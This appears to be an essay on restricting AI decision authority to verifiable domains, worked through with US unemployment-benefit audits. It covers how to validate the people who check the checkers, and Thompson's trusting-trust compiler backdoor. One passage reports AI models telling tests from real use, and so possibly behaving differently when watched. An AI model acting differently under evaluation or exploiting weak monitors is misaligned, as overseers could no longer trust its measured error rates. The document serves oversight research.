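# Limiting AI decisions to what can be checked, and overseeing those who do the checking

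## What the proposal is and why the checks need checking

One proposal for governing artificial intelligence is to let a system decide on its own only where someone can check whether it decided correctly. Because the proposal depends entirely on these checks, it must also specify who makes sure they work. Unemployment benefit in the United States is a useful example. Since 1987, a federal regulation has set out how states must check benefit decisions, and states have begun to use software for parts of the work.

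### One decision, and the terms for describing it

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a worker loses a job and files a claim for benefits. An adjudicator, the official who decides the claim, mainly asks whether the claimant earned enough in the period that counts and whether the job ended through no fault of the claimant. The former employer may respond that the worker quit without reason or was fired for cause. If the accounts conflict, the adjudicator questions one or both sides further, which can take weeks. An undisputed layoff may need almost no questions. Either side can appeal to an administrative law judge.

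An AI system could take the adjudicator's place. It has *decision authority* if its refusals take effect without a person approving them first. A system that drafts refusals for an official to sign does not have this authority, however rarely the official disagrees. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that Kansas already uses automatic adjudication and keeps its staff for cases that need human judgement. Errors can harm many people. A system that Michigan deployed in 2013 falsely accused more than 20,000 claimants of fraud, according to Magesh and colleagues.

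To judge a refusal, we need a *ground truth*, which is a reference answer or an observed outcome to compare it with. For unemployment claims, the nearest thing is a second, slower investigation. Each week, investigators draw a random sample of paid and refused claims. They then contact everyone connected with the claimant's employment, income and search for work, according to *How Does the Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Work?*, a page from the District of Columbia's employment department (DC DOES). Investigators can still get a case wrong, but they have more evidence than the first decision-maker had.

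A *verifiable domain* is a defined set of decisions that something other than the deciding system can show to be correct or incorrect, with acceptable effort and expense and in time to act. Unemployment benefit is too broad a category to be a single verifiable domain. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sorts refusals into monetary ones (the claimant earned too little), separation ones (the way the job ended rules the claimant out) and non-separation ones, which cover matters such as whether the claimant is available for work. A second program can check a monetary refusal almost instantly by repeating the arithmetic on wage records. But two careful adjudicators might disagree about whether somebody who quit over staffing and safety had good cause.

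Time and cost matter as much as the subject. The letter sets a standard of 90 days for re-investigating most sampled claims. That may be soon enough to correct a faulty system, but it is far too late for a claimant who owes rent. The samples are also small, at 150 refusals of each type per state per year. The letter's specimen report for a placeholder state uses 128 completed monetary cases to estimate that 11.55% of such refusals were improper, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points. An audit of that size could not distinguish a rate of 7% from one of 16%. On the specimen's figures, about 2,800 of some 24,300 monetary refusals would be wrong, and the sample would contain about 15 of them, so the other wrongly refused claimants would depend on an appeal.

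*Verification* means checking that an output or a system meets a stated requirement. *Validation* means checking that the requirement, test or measure is right for its purpose. Suppose a program recomputes every monetary refusal from the state's wage file and agrees with the AI each time, so verification succeeds. If an employer never reported its wages, a claimant can still lose money they are legally owed, because matching the wage file is not a reliable test of who qualifies. A similar problem arises in mathematics. Under the framework for checking AI-produced research results in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a wrong reading of a claim can pass if every tool shares it, and only a person who knows what the author meant can catch it.

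A *verifier* is any program, model, test, person or organisation that does the checking. It commits a *false acceptance* when it passes something that is wrong. "Acceptance" refers to the verifier's verdict, not to whether a claimant gets paid, so a reviewer who upholds a wrongful refusal of a claim has falsely accepted that refusal.

### The proposal

An AI system may hold decision authority over a defined use if that use lies within a verifiable domain and someone is actually running the checks. It keeps that authority only while the checks hold. The *verification regime* is the full set of requirements, tests, verifiers and consequences that determine what the system may do.

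Authority attaches to the use because a model on its own does not decide anything. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the thing that acts as

S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness (the surrounding software that supplies instructions, tools, memory and permissions), E the environment in which it operates, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. Test results describe one such S. If the vendor updates the model or the state moves to a new wage database, the agency is running a different system, and it needs a reason to think that the old results carry over. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) takes the same line for outside bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI. Their evaluations should attach to a defined service or decision process,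 including its data, its external tools and the people it affects.

Requiring authority to lapse when the checks fail is stricter than current practice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Control in the Federal-State Unemployment Insurance System* (1987), a state that does not run the audit programme can lose its federal grants for administering benefits. But the regulation forbids the Department of Labor to use sanctions or funding to push states towards particular error rates. There is a decent argument for that restraint, since a state that lost money for every error its auditors found would have a motive to employ auditors who find few. The proposal nevertheless requires that a bad enough result have consequences for an AI system with authority to make decisions, and that someone decide beforehand what counts as bad enough.

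Several groups have proposed versions of this idea. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about how people and AI agents should hand tasks to one another, lists eleven properties of a task that bear on delegation. These include criticality, reversibility and verifiability, which the paper defines by the difficulty and cost of validating the outcome. Mathematical proofs and formally checked code are highly verifiable, so they allow what the paper calls "trustless" delegation. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so it needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight.

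A later passage in the same paper is stricter. Under "contract-first decomposition", delegating a task depends on being able to verify its outcome precisely, and a system should keep splitting any task that is too subjective, costly or complex to verify until the pieces match the available checks. In a benefit claim, the dates, wages and employer's statement can each be checked separately. But further splitting does not remove the question of whether together they amount to good cause for quitting.

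Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, apply the idea to deployment in fields such as health care, credit and criminal justice. They want authorisation to cover one domain at a time, with independent checks, monitoring after release, a named party accountable for the system, a route of appeal and a procedure for withdrawal. They also propose a reporting standard, Verification Coverage, to record whether these are in place. Their main reason for limiting the domain is that a model can do well on one task and badly on a related one, so success with monetary refusals is little evidence of success with disputed resignations. They respond to the objection that some domains have no verifier by saying that the proposal is meant to restrict AI in those domains, where it may advise a named human but may not make consequential decisions by itself.

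The two papers disagree about whether trust can replace a check. Konrad and colleagues say it cannot. Tomašev and colleagues leave some room for it, but they base an agent's reputation on a verifiable record of past work, and it is hard to see where that record would come from in a field where nobody could check the earlier work.

The proposal does not imply that a system should decide whenever someone can check it. Konrad and colleagues say that meeting their standard allows an institution to consider deploying a system but does not require deployment. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) would limit reliance on a system to what the evidence for it warrants, and adds that separate legal constraints still apply even when validation is strong.

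### Two rules that resemble it

If a person must approve every output, the system has no decision authority. Nevada adopted this rule for unemployment benefit appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a Google tool reviews the evidence from a hearing and drafts a ruling, and the referee, the state employee who conducts the hearing, must sign it. Officials expect the draft to take five minutes and the human review another 10 to 30. The contract requires the tool to reach decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten.

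The signature settles who issues the ruling, but the contract's target does not measure how many bad drafts the referee will catch. One state senator, Skip Daly, expects people to get comfortable with the tool and rely on it. Tomašev and colleagues describe how that can leave a person with authority in name only, who is there mainly to absorb the liability. The verification proposal treats the referee as a verifier like any other, so somebody has to measure how often the referee approves a bad draft. Unlike the approval rule, the proposal would let software refuse some claims without a signature, given a good independent check. It is also stricter than that rule, because it would give no credit for a signature whose effect on errors nobody had measured.

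The other rule holds that no one should use a model for serious decisions until someone can explain its inner workings. Konrad and colleagues call the strong form of this demand the open-box fallacy. They argue that societies let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons reach judgements, relying on evidence of competence, monitoring of outcomes, malpractice liability and the power to withdraw permission. Explanation is unnecessary where others can check the output, and it is not enough if nobody is monitoring the system or able to withdraw it. They concede that looking inside a model may be the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and they keep it as one source of evidence among several.

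A dispute in Arkansas supports both testing an algorithm's results and explaining how it works. The state used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Kevin De Liban, who sued the state and won, told Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that the state had not projected the size of the cuts, and that for over a year and a half nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked. The state could have projected the cuts by running the algorithm on existing cases, without understanding its internals. But De Liban recognised how absurdly the algorithm treated people's care needs by working out the mechanism himself, and no check had found that fault.

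Explaining a model's internals also differs from giving a claimant reasons. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a state to tell claimants enough to understand the determination, the reasons for it and their right to appeal. The state must also name the employer who reported the wages, so the worker can check the record. This duty remains under any version of the proposal. It strengthens the checks because a worker who reads the notice can spot a missing employer, which recomputing the result from the wage file would not reveal.

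### Four layers

Someone has to establish that a check works, and someone else has to be accountable for that person's work. This gives four layers, and American unemployment insurance already has a version of each.

| Layer | What happens there | Unemployment benefit in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The decision | A person or system grants or refuses a claim | A state adjudicator, or an AI system in that place |
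| 2. The check | A verifier compares decisions with ground truth | State investigators, in a unit independent of the staff whose work they examine, re-investigate a sample |
| 3. Validation of the check | Someone tests whether the check catches errors and measures the right thing | The Department of Labor reviews samples and procedures and validates the method |
| 4. Oversight of the validator | Someone with power over the validator examines its work | By law, the Department reports an estimate of improper payments to the Office of Management and Budget |

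The upper layers matter so much because a verifier that misses errors will report too low an error rate. Let *e* be the share of refusals that are wrong and *f* the share of those wrong refusals that the verifier falsely accepts. A verifier that examines every refusal and raises no false alarms will report an error rate of *e*(1 − *f*). Suppose 5% of refusals are wrong and reviewers miss 60% of the wrong ones. They will report an error rate of 2%. If the agency has said that the AI loses its authority above 3%, the AI will keep it despite a true error rate of 5%. Reviewing ten times as many refusals would make the 2% estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate.

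The remedy is to measure *f*. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, suggests three ways to check the reviewers: have people periodically do the work without AI, bring in outside reviewers, and plant known errors to see how many the reviewers detect (a *planted-fault test*). If the planted errors resemble the real ones, the test shows that reviewers miss 60%, and dividing the reported 2% by 0.4 gives the true 5%.

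Suppose instead that the testers plant only arithmetic errors, of which reviewers miss 10%, while most of the real errors come from missing employers. The corrected estimate is 2% divided by 0.9, or about 2.2%. The AI passes again, and this time the agency can say that it has tested its reviewers. The reviewers may be diligent and the testers honest. The problem is which errors the testers chose to plant, and the first two layers would not reveal it.

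Testers whose next contract depends on a smooth result have little reason to make the planted errors harder, even if they are too easy. If nobody else can inspect the planted cases, demand new ones or replace the testers, the problem can go unnoticed, leaving the 10% figure in place year after year and making every estimate based on it wrong too. Financial pressure can have the same effect even when everyone acts in good faith. *HAIF* acknowledges that its safeguards add overhead and may be the first thing dropped under pressure.

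Each added checker also needs to be checked. When agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, Tomašev and colleagues propose that A monitor how well B monitors C and that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring, which makes the arrangement only as reliable as the certifier.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Theory can establish which decisions can be checked with less work than redoing them, and under what assumptions a chain of checkers can stop. Whether a particular benefits office meets those assumptions is an empirical question. Experiments on AI verifiers, human reviewers and paid auditors can directly measure how often errors are accepted, because the experimenter knows where the errors are, but the rates are specific to the errors and incentives the experimenter chose. For the third layer, records of mistakes in tests, answer keys and proof checkers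 show how a trusted standard goes wrong. They give only a minimum count, since they contain only the mistakes that somebody found.

Deployed systems in public services and medicine show what happens to people when a check is missing or weak, and how long correction takes, but they seldom allow a clean comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The longest record for the fourth layer comes from other industries, some of which have overseen inspectors and auditors for decades under commercial pressure. It is unclear how closely their products resemble AI systems that change every few months. Audit laws and agreements show what powers governments and companies have granted to outside checkers, but most are too recent to show whether those powers reduce errors.

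## Theory: which decisions can be checked

A refusal of unemployment benefit may depend on a calculation, a fact about the past, or a judgement about whether someone behaved reasonably. Each needs a different kind of verifier, which Konrad and colleagues classify as formal, empirical or social-normative.

A *formal* verifier gives a definite verdict within a system of exact rules. Examples are a proof assistant, which checks every step of a mathematical proof, and a program that recomputes a claimant's wages. The weak point is that the verifier cannot check whether the real question was translated correctly into a formal one.

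An *empirical* verifier relies on observation, as in a clinical trial or a count of crashes, and supports its conclusion only with some probability. Konrad and colleagues put software test suites in this class because even a large suite is incomplete. Observation can also mislead if a system behaves differently when tested. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, against 92% for people.

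A *social-normative* verifier is an institution, such as an appeal tribunal, that judges whether a decision about someone's rights or opportunities was acceptable. American credit law supports this kind of check by requiring lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. An applicant can contest those reasons, but the public usually cannot see how often appeals change the outcome or whether the lender's model is getting worse. Two tribunals can also reach opposite conclusions even when neither has made an identifiable mistake.

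### Rules, standards and a benefit claim

The wording of the law often determines which class of verifier is available. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two ways of writing it. The content of a rule, such as a minimum amount of earnings, is set before anyone acts. The content of a standard is set afterwards, as when an adjudicator decides whether a worker had "good cause" to quit. A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard but is easier to use, both for people working out how to behave and for officials judging what they did.

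Kaplow treats this distinction as separate from the one between simple and complex laws. The separation matters for software because a program can apply a formula with forty terms but has no fixed way to apply the two words "good cause". A rule also tends to cover some people it should leave out and miss others it should include. A verifier can confirm that such a rule was applied faithfully, which is verification, without validating the rule itself.

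The table splits a benefit claim into its conditions to show how much of the claim a fixed check can settle. The last two rows apply when the agency accuses a claimant of fraud.

| Condition | What a fixed check can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Enough earnings | Whether the wages on file reach the legal minimum | Whether the employer reported all the wages |
| Enough weeks worked | Whether the payroll records show the required number | Whether the records are complete |
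| A false statement | Whether the claimant's weekly report matches the payroll | Whether the payroll or the report is wrong |
| Intent to deceive | Nothing | What the claimant knew and meant |

A claimant must meet every condition to receive benefit, so failing one is enough for a refusal. If the wage file is accurate, software that finds too few earnings can therefore settle a refusal, but finding enough earnings does not settle a grant. In a fraud case, the same kind of check can settle the matter only in the claimant's favour. The agency must establish both a false statement and an intent to deceive, so a matching payroll record can clear a claimant. A mismatch is not enough to prove fraud, because people also misreport earnings when they are confused about dates or about gross and net pay. Software that treats every mismatch as fraud does not test for intent.

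### Why some outcomes stay hidden

Even a clearly worded decision may be impossible to check in time. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Against Predictive Optimization* that a lender may need years to learn whether a borrower defaults. The lender could use a faulty model to decide thousands more applications before it had evidence of the fault.

The obvious response to delay is to measure something that shows up sooner or is easier to record than the real goal. ImpactPro, a tool from the health company Optum, helps decide which patients enter a programme for people at high medical risk. It predicts the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needs. Wang and colleagues explain that unequal access to care makes cost a poor guide to need. Someone who cannot get to a doctor costs little, however ill they are. A verifier that compared predicted costs with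 actual costs could pass the tool every year without noticing that it underestimates such patients' needs.

Even with plenty of data, people sometimes disagree about what would count as a correct decision. Suppose a tool labels defendants high or low risk, and in both of two groups 60% of the high-risk people and 20% of the low-risk people go on to reoffend. The tool is fair in the sense that its labels mean the same thing in each group. If half of group A reoffends, the tool must have labelled 75 in every 100 of its members high risk, including 30 of the 50 who do not reoffend, or 60%. If 30% of group B reoffends, the tool must have labelled 25 in every 100 high risk, including 10 of the 70 who do not reoffend, or 14%. The tool is therefore unfair in a second sense, because people who do not reoffend are much more likely to be labelled high risk if they belong to group A. Wang and colleagues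 cite theorems showing that this conflict is unavoidable whenever the groups' underlying rates differ. With more data, we could measure both kinds of fairness more precisely, but someone would still have to choose between them.

Decisions are hardest to check when they determine which outcomes anyone sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes this for bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. The same problem arises in lending. Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of those 600 default, a rate of 5%. The 400 refused applicants never had a loan to repay, so the lender can't tell from its records whether 5% of them would have defaulted, which would mean it wrongly refused 380 people, or half would have, which would mean it wrongly refused 200.

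Comparing decision-makers can recover part of the missing evidence. If cases are assigned to judges at random and some judges release more people than others, the lenient judges' cases show what might have happened to some of the defendants whom stricter judges detained, but not to those whom every judge would detain. A lender could get the missing evidence by accepting a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, at some cost, but few courts would release defendants at random. Researchers are still working on the problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues have developed new statistical methods for evaluating systems under selective labels and demonstrated them in a criminal justice setting (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

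The unemployment audit avoids the problem because benefit decisions mostly concern the past. A claimant's past wages are the same whether the claim is paid or refused, so investigators can sample refusals as well as payments. Whether a decision can be checked can thus depend on whether it concerns what someone did or what they will do.

### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang and colleagues use the term *predictive optimisation* for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS, which scores defendants awaiting trial, and tools for screening families, job applicants and borrowers. Their definition excludes software that applies existing welfare rules, because such software doesn't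 learn a rule from data or predict anything.

Two of the seven objections concern proxies and the mismatch between training data and real cases. A third is that an accurate prediction may not show which action would help. A college might correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because of failing grades and the other because of a move to another city, but tutoring would help only the first. The decision can also change the outcome. A high bail amount, set because a defendant seemed likely to reoffend, can itself make reoffending more likely. If the defendant then reoffended, an auditor would score the prediction as correct.

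Their remaining objections concern the limits of predicting social outcomes, unequal performance between groups, the expense of providing proper appeals, and the incentives that a score creates. To show the limits of prediction, they cite a finding that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a linear model with two inputs nearly matched it. To show the problem with incentives, they describe a proposed score that would have allocated kidneys by how long each patient was likely to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get one, which would have weakened their reason to look after failing kidneys.

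Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise. In the abstract of the later journal version, Wang and colleagues (2024) put the thesis differently, saying that these concerns cause predictive optimisation to fail on its own terms.

By contrast, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems need only a prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying the umbrella does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem of this kind. They say that even Kleinberg's main example, choosing patients for hip and knee replacements, needs more than a prediction.

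Johnson and Zhang instead defend prediction by comparing it with the rules that agencies write by hand. Those rules often have vague goals and crude cut-offs, and agencies rarely test whether they work. Wang and colleagues accept much of this but reply that agencies could test their rules, and that simple formulas match machine learning on a range of tasks. Human judgement is also a weak alternative because it is inconsistent, expensive and sometimes biased.

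The eight case studies are good evidence that these flaws are common in prominent systems, but weaker evidence against the whole category, because Wang and colleagues chose the cases for their importance and rated some of the evidence as partial or circumstantial. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes a more case-by-case approach. It proposes questions to ask about a predictive task before building anything, including whether the available data can support it. The verification proposal places the same burden of proof on developers that Wang and colleagues recommend, but leaves them a way to meet it, for example by running a trial that measures how the decisions affect people.

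### How much checking is enough

Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that someone catches in time to prevent the harm, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of checking one decision. The expected cost per decision is then

*e*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c*.

With an error rate of 2%, a loss of $5,000 per error and a verifier that catches 90% of errors, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × $5,000, or $10 per decision, plus the cost of the check. If the verifier catches only half of the errors, the $10 rises to $50. An agency that has never measured *d* would not notice the difference, because the system makes the same number of errors either way.

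The value of *d* also determines whether the check is worth paying for. Without a check, the expected loss would be $100. A check that costs $70 per decision saves $90 if it catches 90% of errors, but only $50 if it catches half. Catching an error requires looking at the case, recognising the mistake and acting in time, so *d* can be much lower than the verifier's accuracy. A reviewer who recognises 90% of errors but sees only one decision in ten catches only 9% of all errors, which leaves an expected loss of $91.

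The formula is an average, so it works badly if the missed errors are the most harmful ones. It also adds together costs that fall on different people. The agency pays for checking, while the claimant bears most of the loss from a wrongful refusal, so an agency that looks only at its own budget will check too little.

Showing that *e* is low takes many cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *n* of roughly 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without an error, or about 4,700 if one error turns up. The unemployment audit samples 150 cases a year, so a year without errors would show only that the error rate for that type of refusal was below 2%. A state would need 20 such years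 to reach 3,000 cases, and it would probably replace the software several times in that period.

The rule assumes that the verifier recognises every error in the sample. If it misses half, 3,000 cases with no errors found show only that the true error rate is below about 2 in 1,000. The result also applies only to cases like those sampled, however large the sample. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, another tool for scoring defendants before trial, used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. The tool's risk thresholds were therefore badly wrong there, and courts detained too many people.

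### Why unchecked delegation can spread

If checking is expensive, organisations may hand decisions to AI without it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this as a race between two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. They write the cost of verifying it as

*c*ₕ = *w* × *t* / *S*,

where *t* is the time until the truth about the outcome emerges, *S* is the checker's experience and *w* is the wage that such experience commands. The truth about a programming error may emerge in milliseconds, and about a start-up investment only after years. Experience helps, because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it. But if doubling a checker's experience triples the wage, verification becomes 50% more expensive.

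The two costs divide work into four zones. Some tasks are cheap to automate and affordable to verify, some are affordable to verify but expensive to automate, and some are expensive both to automate and to verify. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and Catalini and colleagues call this zone the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm can profit from automating these tasks while its customers or the public bear much of the risk.

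Catalini and colleagues summarise the danger as a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. This measure can understate the problem. Tasks in the safe zone count towards both shares and cancel out, so the gap equals the runaway zone (tasks that AI can do affordably but people cannot verify affordably) minus the tasks that people can verify affordably but AI cannot yet do affordably. If each of those groups covers 30% of tasks, the gap is zero, even though 30% of tasks are open to unchecked automation. A regulator would do better to track the runaway zone directly.

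Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow for two further reasons. Automating junior work removes the practice through which people become expert checkers, and using AI to check AI creates false confidence if both systems miss the same errors. The theory is less convincing as a forecast for every field. They reclassify any check that becomes measurable, such as a software test, from verification to execution, so verification stays scarce partly by definition. Their argument fits best where the truth emerges slowly or where people must judge it.

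Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study how an individual worker chooses between doing a task by hand, giving it to an AI and checking the result, and giving it to the AI without checking. In their numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Delegating without checking lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, so the worker loses a tenth of 14 units, or 1.4. A worker who is poor at checking will do the task by hand while the effort is less than 1.4 units, and will hand everything to the AI unchecked once the effort is greater. At that point the employer loses 2.6 units per task from the extra failures and gets back only 0.42 through the worker's saved effort.

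The switch is abrupt because the benefit grows in proportion to the share of work delegated, so if delegating a little is worthwhile, delegating everything is more so. When Huang and colleagues add a further penalty that rises as workers delegate more, the switch becomes gradual, but workers still delegate too much. Improving the AI can make results worse for a while. If its success rate rises to 70%, the effort needed to trigger unchecked delegation falls from 1.4 units to 0.7, so more workers stop checking while the AI is still less reliable than they are. An agency that measured its reviewers before a software upgrade would need to measure them again afterwards.

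The model is an argument about incentives, and Huang and colleagues do not claim to have tested it. They illustrate how real data might fit it with one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician alone got 17 completely right, and the AI alone got 14. With the AI, the clinician got 15 completely right and took about a third less time. On the model's assumptions, this means the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, though a difference of two or three cases could easily be chance.

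### Writing the limit down in advance

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a formal way to specify what a system may do alone. Their *delegation envelope* is the set of actions that an institution has authorised beforehand. An action *a* falls inside it only if four conditions hold: the system has understood the task (*σ*), used permitted evidence (*ε*), followed an approved procedure (*π*) and acted within its authority (*ι*). Since a system often cannot be certain of these, they also give a version with probabilities:

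Pr[*σ*(*a*) and *ε*(*a*) and *π*(*a*) and *ι*(*a*)] ≥ *α*(*R*(*a*)).

Here *R* is the severity of the action and *α* is the confidence it requires, which never falls as severity rises. In Armesto and Kolb's example, a company asks an AI to rebook an employee's trip after a meeting moves. The system may hold a new fare on its own if the flight is domestic, in the same cabin and at most $200 more expensive. It must refer the decision to a person if the trip involves international travel or a possible visa problem. They add that steps that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together. A company may let someone draft a payment instruction or approve one, but not do both for the same payment.

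They do not say how high *α* should be, but the loss formula suggests an answer. If asking an official costs $20 and settles the question, a system should act alone only when its chance of error times the loss is below $20. That means confidence above 99.6% for a $5,000 loss, but only above 60% for a formatting mistake that costs $50 to fix.

These thresholds are useful only if the probability is accurate. If the same model proposes an action and estimates the chance that it is permitted, its mistakes can affect both the proposal and the estimate. An envelope also specifies what is permitted before the action, whereas the verification proposal requires that someone can find out afterwards whether the decision was right. A benefits agency could write a clear envelope that let software decide every "good cause" case. The proposal would still forbid this unless a verifier could show, at reasonable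 cost, whether those decisions were correct.

### Objections to the restriction

Critics can fairly say the rule would exclude useful judgement. An AI might decide disputed resignations better than an overworked adjudicator, and claimants would get their money sooner, but nobody can know that its decisions are better without being able to check them. Konrad and colleagues would still let the AI advise an official. They cite a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly.

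That reply also applies to the adjudicator, whose judgements are just as hard to check. The better reason to treat software differently is that a single fault can repeat across every similar case, while the mistakes of a hundred adjudicators will vary. This justifies more caution about software, but an agency should still count the harm from delay when deciding how much checking to require.

How much institutions lose under the restriction also depends on how quickly they could use AI without it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effect on society more than progress in its capabilities does. If they are right, an agency that has to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures anyway would lose less by waiting for a good check than one that is otherwise ready to hand over its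 decisions.

Competition may make such limits hard to keep. According to Murray in *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini argues that calls to restrict AI to assisting people are unlikely to hold because firms face too much pressure to deploy it. Catalini would instead invest in monitoring tools and bring people back in when needed. This is a strong objection to relying on firms to restrain themselves. It is a weaker objection to a legal limit on a benefits agency, which has no competitors, although a tight budget can create similar pressure.

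More seriously, the rule might change what institutions try to do. If software may decide only what a verifier can check, an agency has a reason to replace "good cause" with a list of approved reasons for quitting. Decisions would become faster and easier to audit, but a worker with a good reason that wasn't on the list would lose. Wang and colleagues see a similar bias in criminal justice, where prediction suits decisions about locking people up better than it suits rehabilitation. Validation can reveal that a measure has drifted from its purpose, but an agency may be content with the drift. A stronger safeguard would be to let only the legislature turn a standard into a rule, because the agency benefits from automation.

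Finally, a way of making decisions can be checkable and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that grants driving licences to teenagers according to their predicted risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first, and anyone can count them. But wealth and neighbourhood turn out to be strong predictors, so the state refuses licences to poorer teenagers, who cannot find out why or appeal effectively. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) requires those who give decision support to offer a justification that convinces the people they deal with, and to actively seek out as many different counterarguments as possible. An accident count meets neither condition. The route of appeal that Konrad and colleagues require would answer part of this objection. Voters and legislators would still have to decide, before anyone tested the software, whether the state should ration licences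 by predicted risk at all.

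## Theory: where a chain of checkers can end

If a verifier misses errors, a bad system looks safe, so someone has to validate the verifier. Whoever does that is also giving a verdict, so someone has to validate them too. The chain of checkers therefore either never ends, loops back on itself, or stops at something people trust without a check.

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. Hurwicz (2007) observes in his economics Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, that an infinity of guardians "is not usually available". A chain of checkers must therefore usually end with one that nobody checks, but that does not make every stopping point equally bad. Trusting a short program that anyone can read is very different from trusting a consultant whose next contract depends on the verdict. How good a stopping point is depends on how much people have to take on trust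 and whether anyone would notice if that trust were misplaced.

### A small core that many people can inspect

Most of the code in a proof assistant searches for proofs, fills in routine steps and displays the results. This code must produce a complete record of the proof, which a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks against the statement. The design follows the *de Bruijn criterion*, which requires that a separate, simple program be able to check every proof. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that a poor search route or a bug in a simplification routine cannot turn a false statement into a theorem.

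A small kernel helps because longer programs tend to contain more bugs. In *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, Wiedijk cites a rate of about two bugs per thousand lines for production software. At that rate, a proof assistant of 500,000 lines would have about 1,000 bugs, and a kernel of 2,000 lines about four. People can also read 2,000 lines and write competing kernels. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof assistant, invites anyone to submit a kernel, because disagreements between kernels expose bugs that no single kernel would reveal.

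In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) goes further and proves parts of a Lean kernel correct, which has already exposed one serious bug. But Lean also checks this proof, so the chain of checkers is circular, and a flaw in Lean could in principle prevent its own detection.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that early proposals to prove programs correct would fail. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it and use the result. Even with this scrutiny, one published proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. They said nobody would give the same attention to a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program.

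Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, could answer thirty years later that researchers had verified compilers and parts of operating systems. They also quote an earlier reply by W. D. Maurer. A compiler translates the source code that people write into machine instructions, and Maurer pointed out that nobody reads those instructions either, since people trust the compiler.

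*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) shows how a trusted compiler can hide malicious code. Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, altered a compiler in two ways. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him log in as any user. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both alterations again. He could then delete them from the compiler's source code. Someone who read the source of both programs would find nothing wrong, yet every new compiler would still contain the trick. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they can't trust, and that a similar trick in the hardware's built-in code would be almost impossible to detect.

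Even a kernel that thousands of people have read therefore depends on a compiler and a computer. Programmers can look for Thompson's trick with a second compiler of unrelated origin. They compile the clean source with both compilers, use each result to compile the source again, and compare the two final programs. A difference suggests that one compiler has added something. The test fails if both compilers contain the same trick, so it depends on the compilers being independent.

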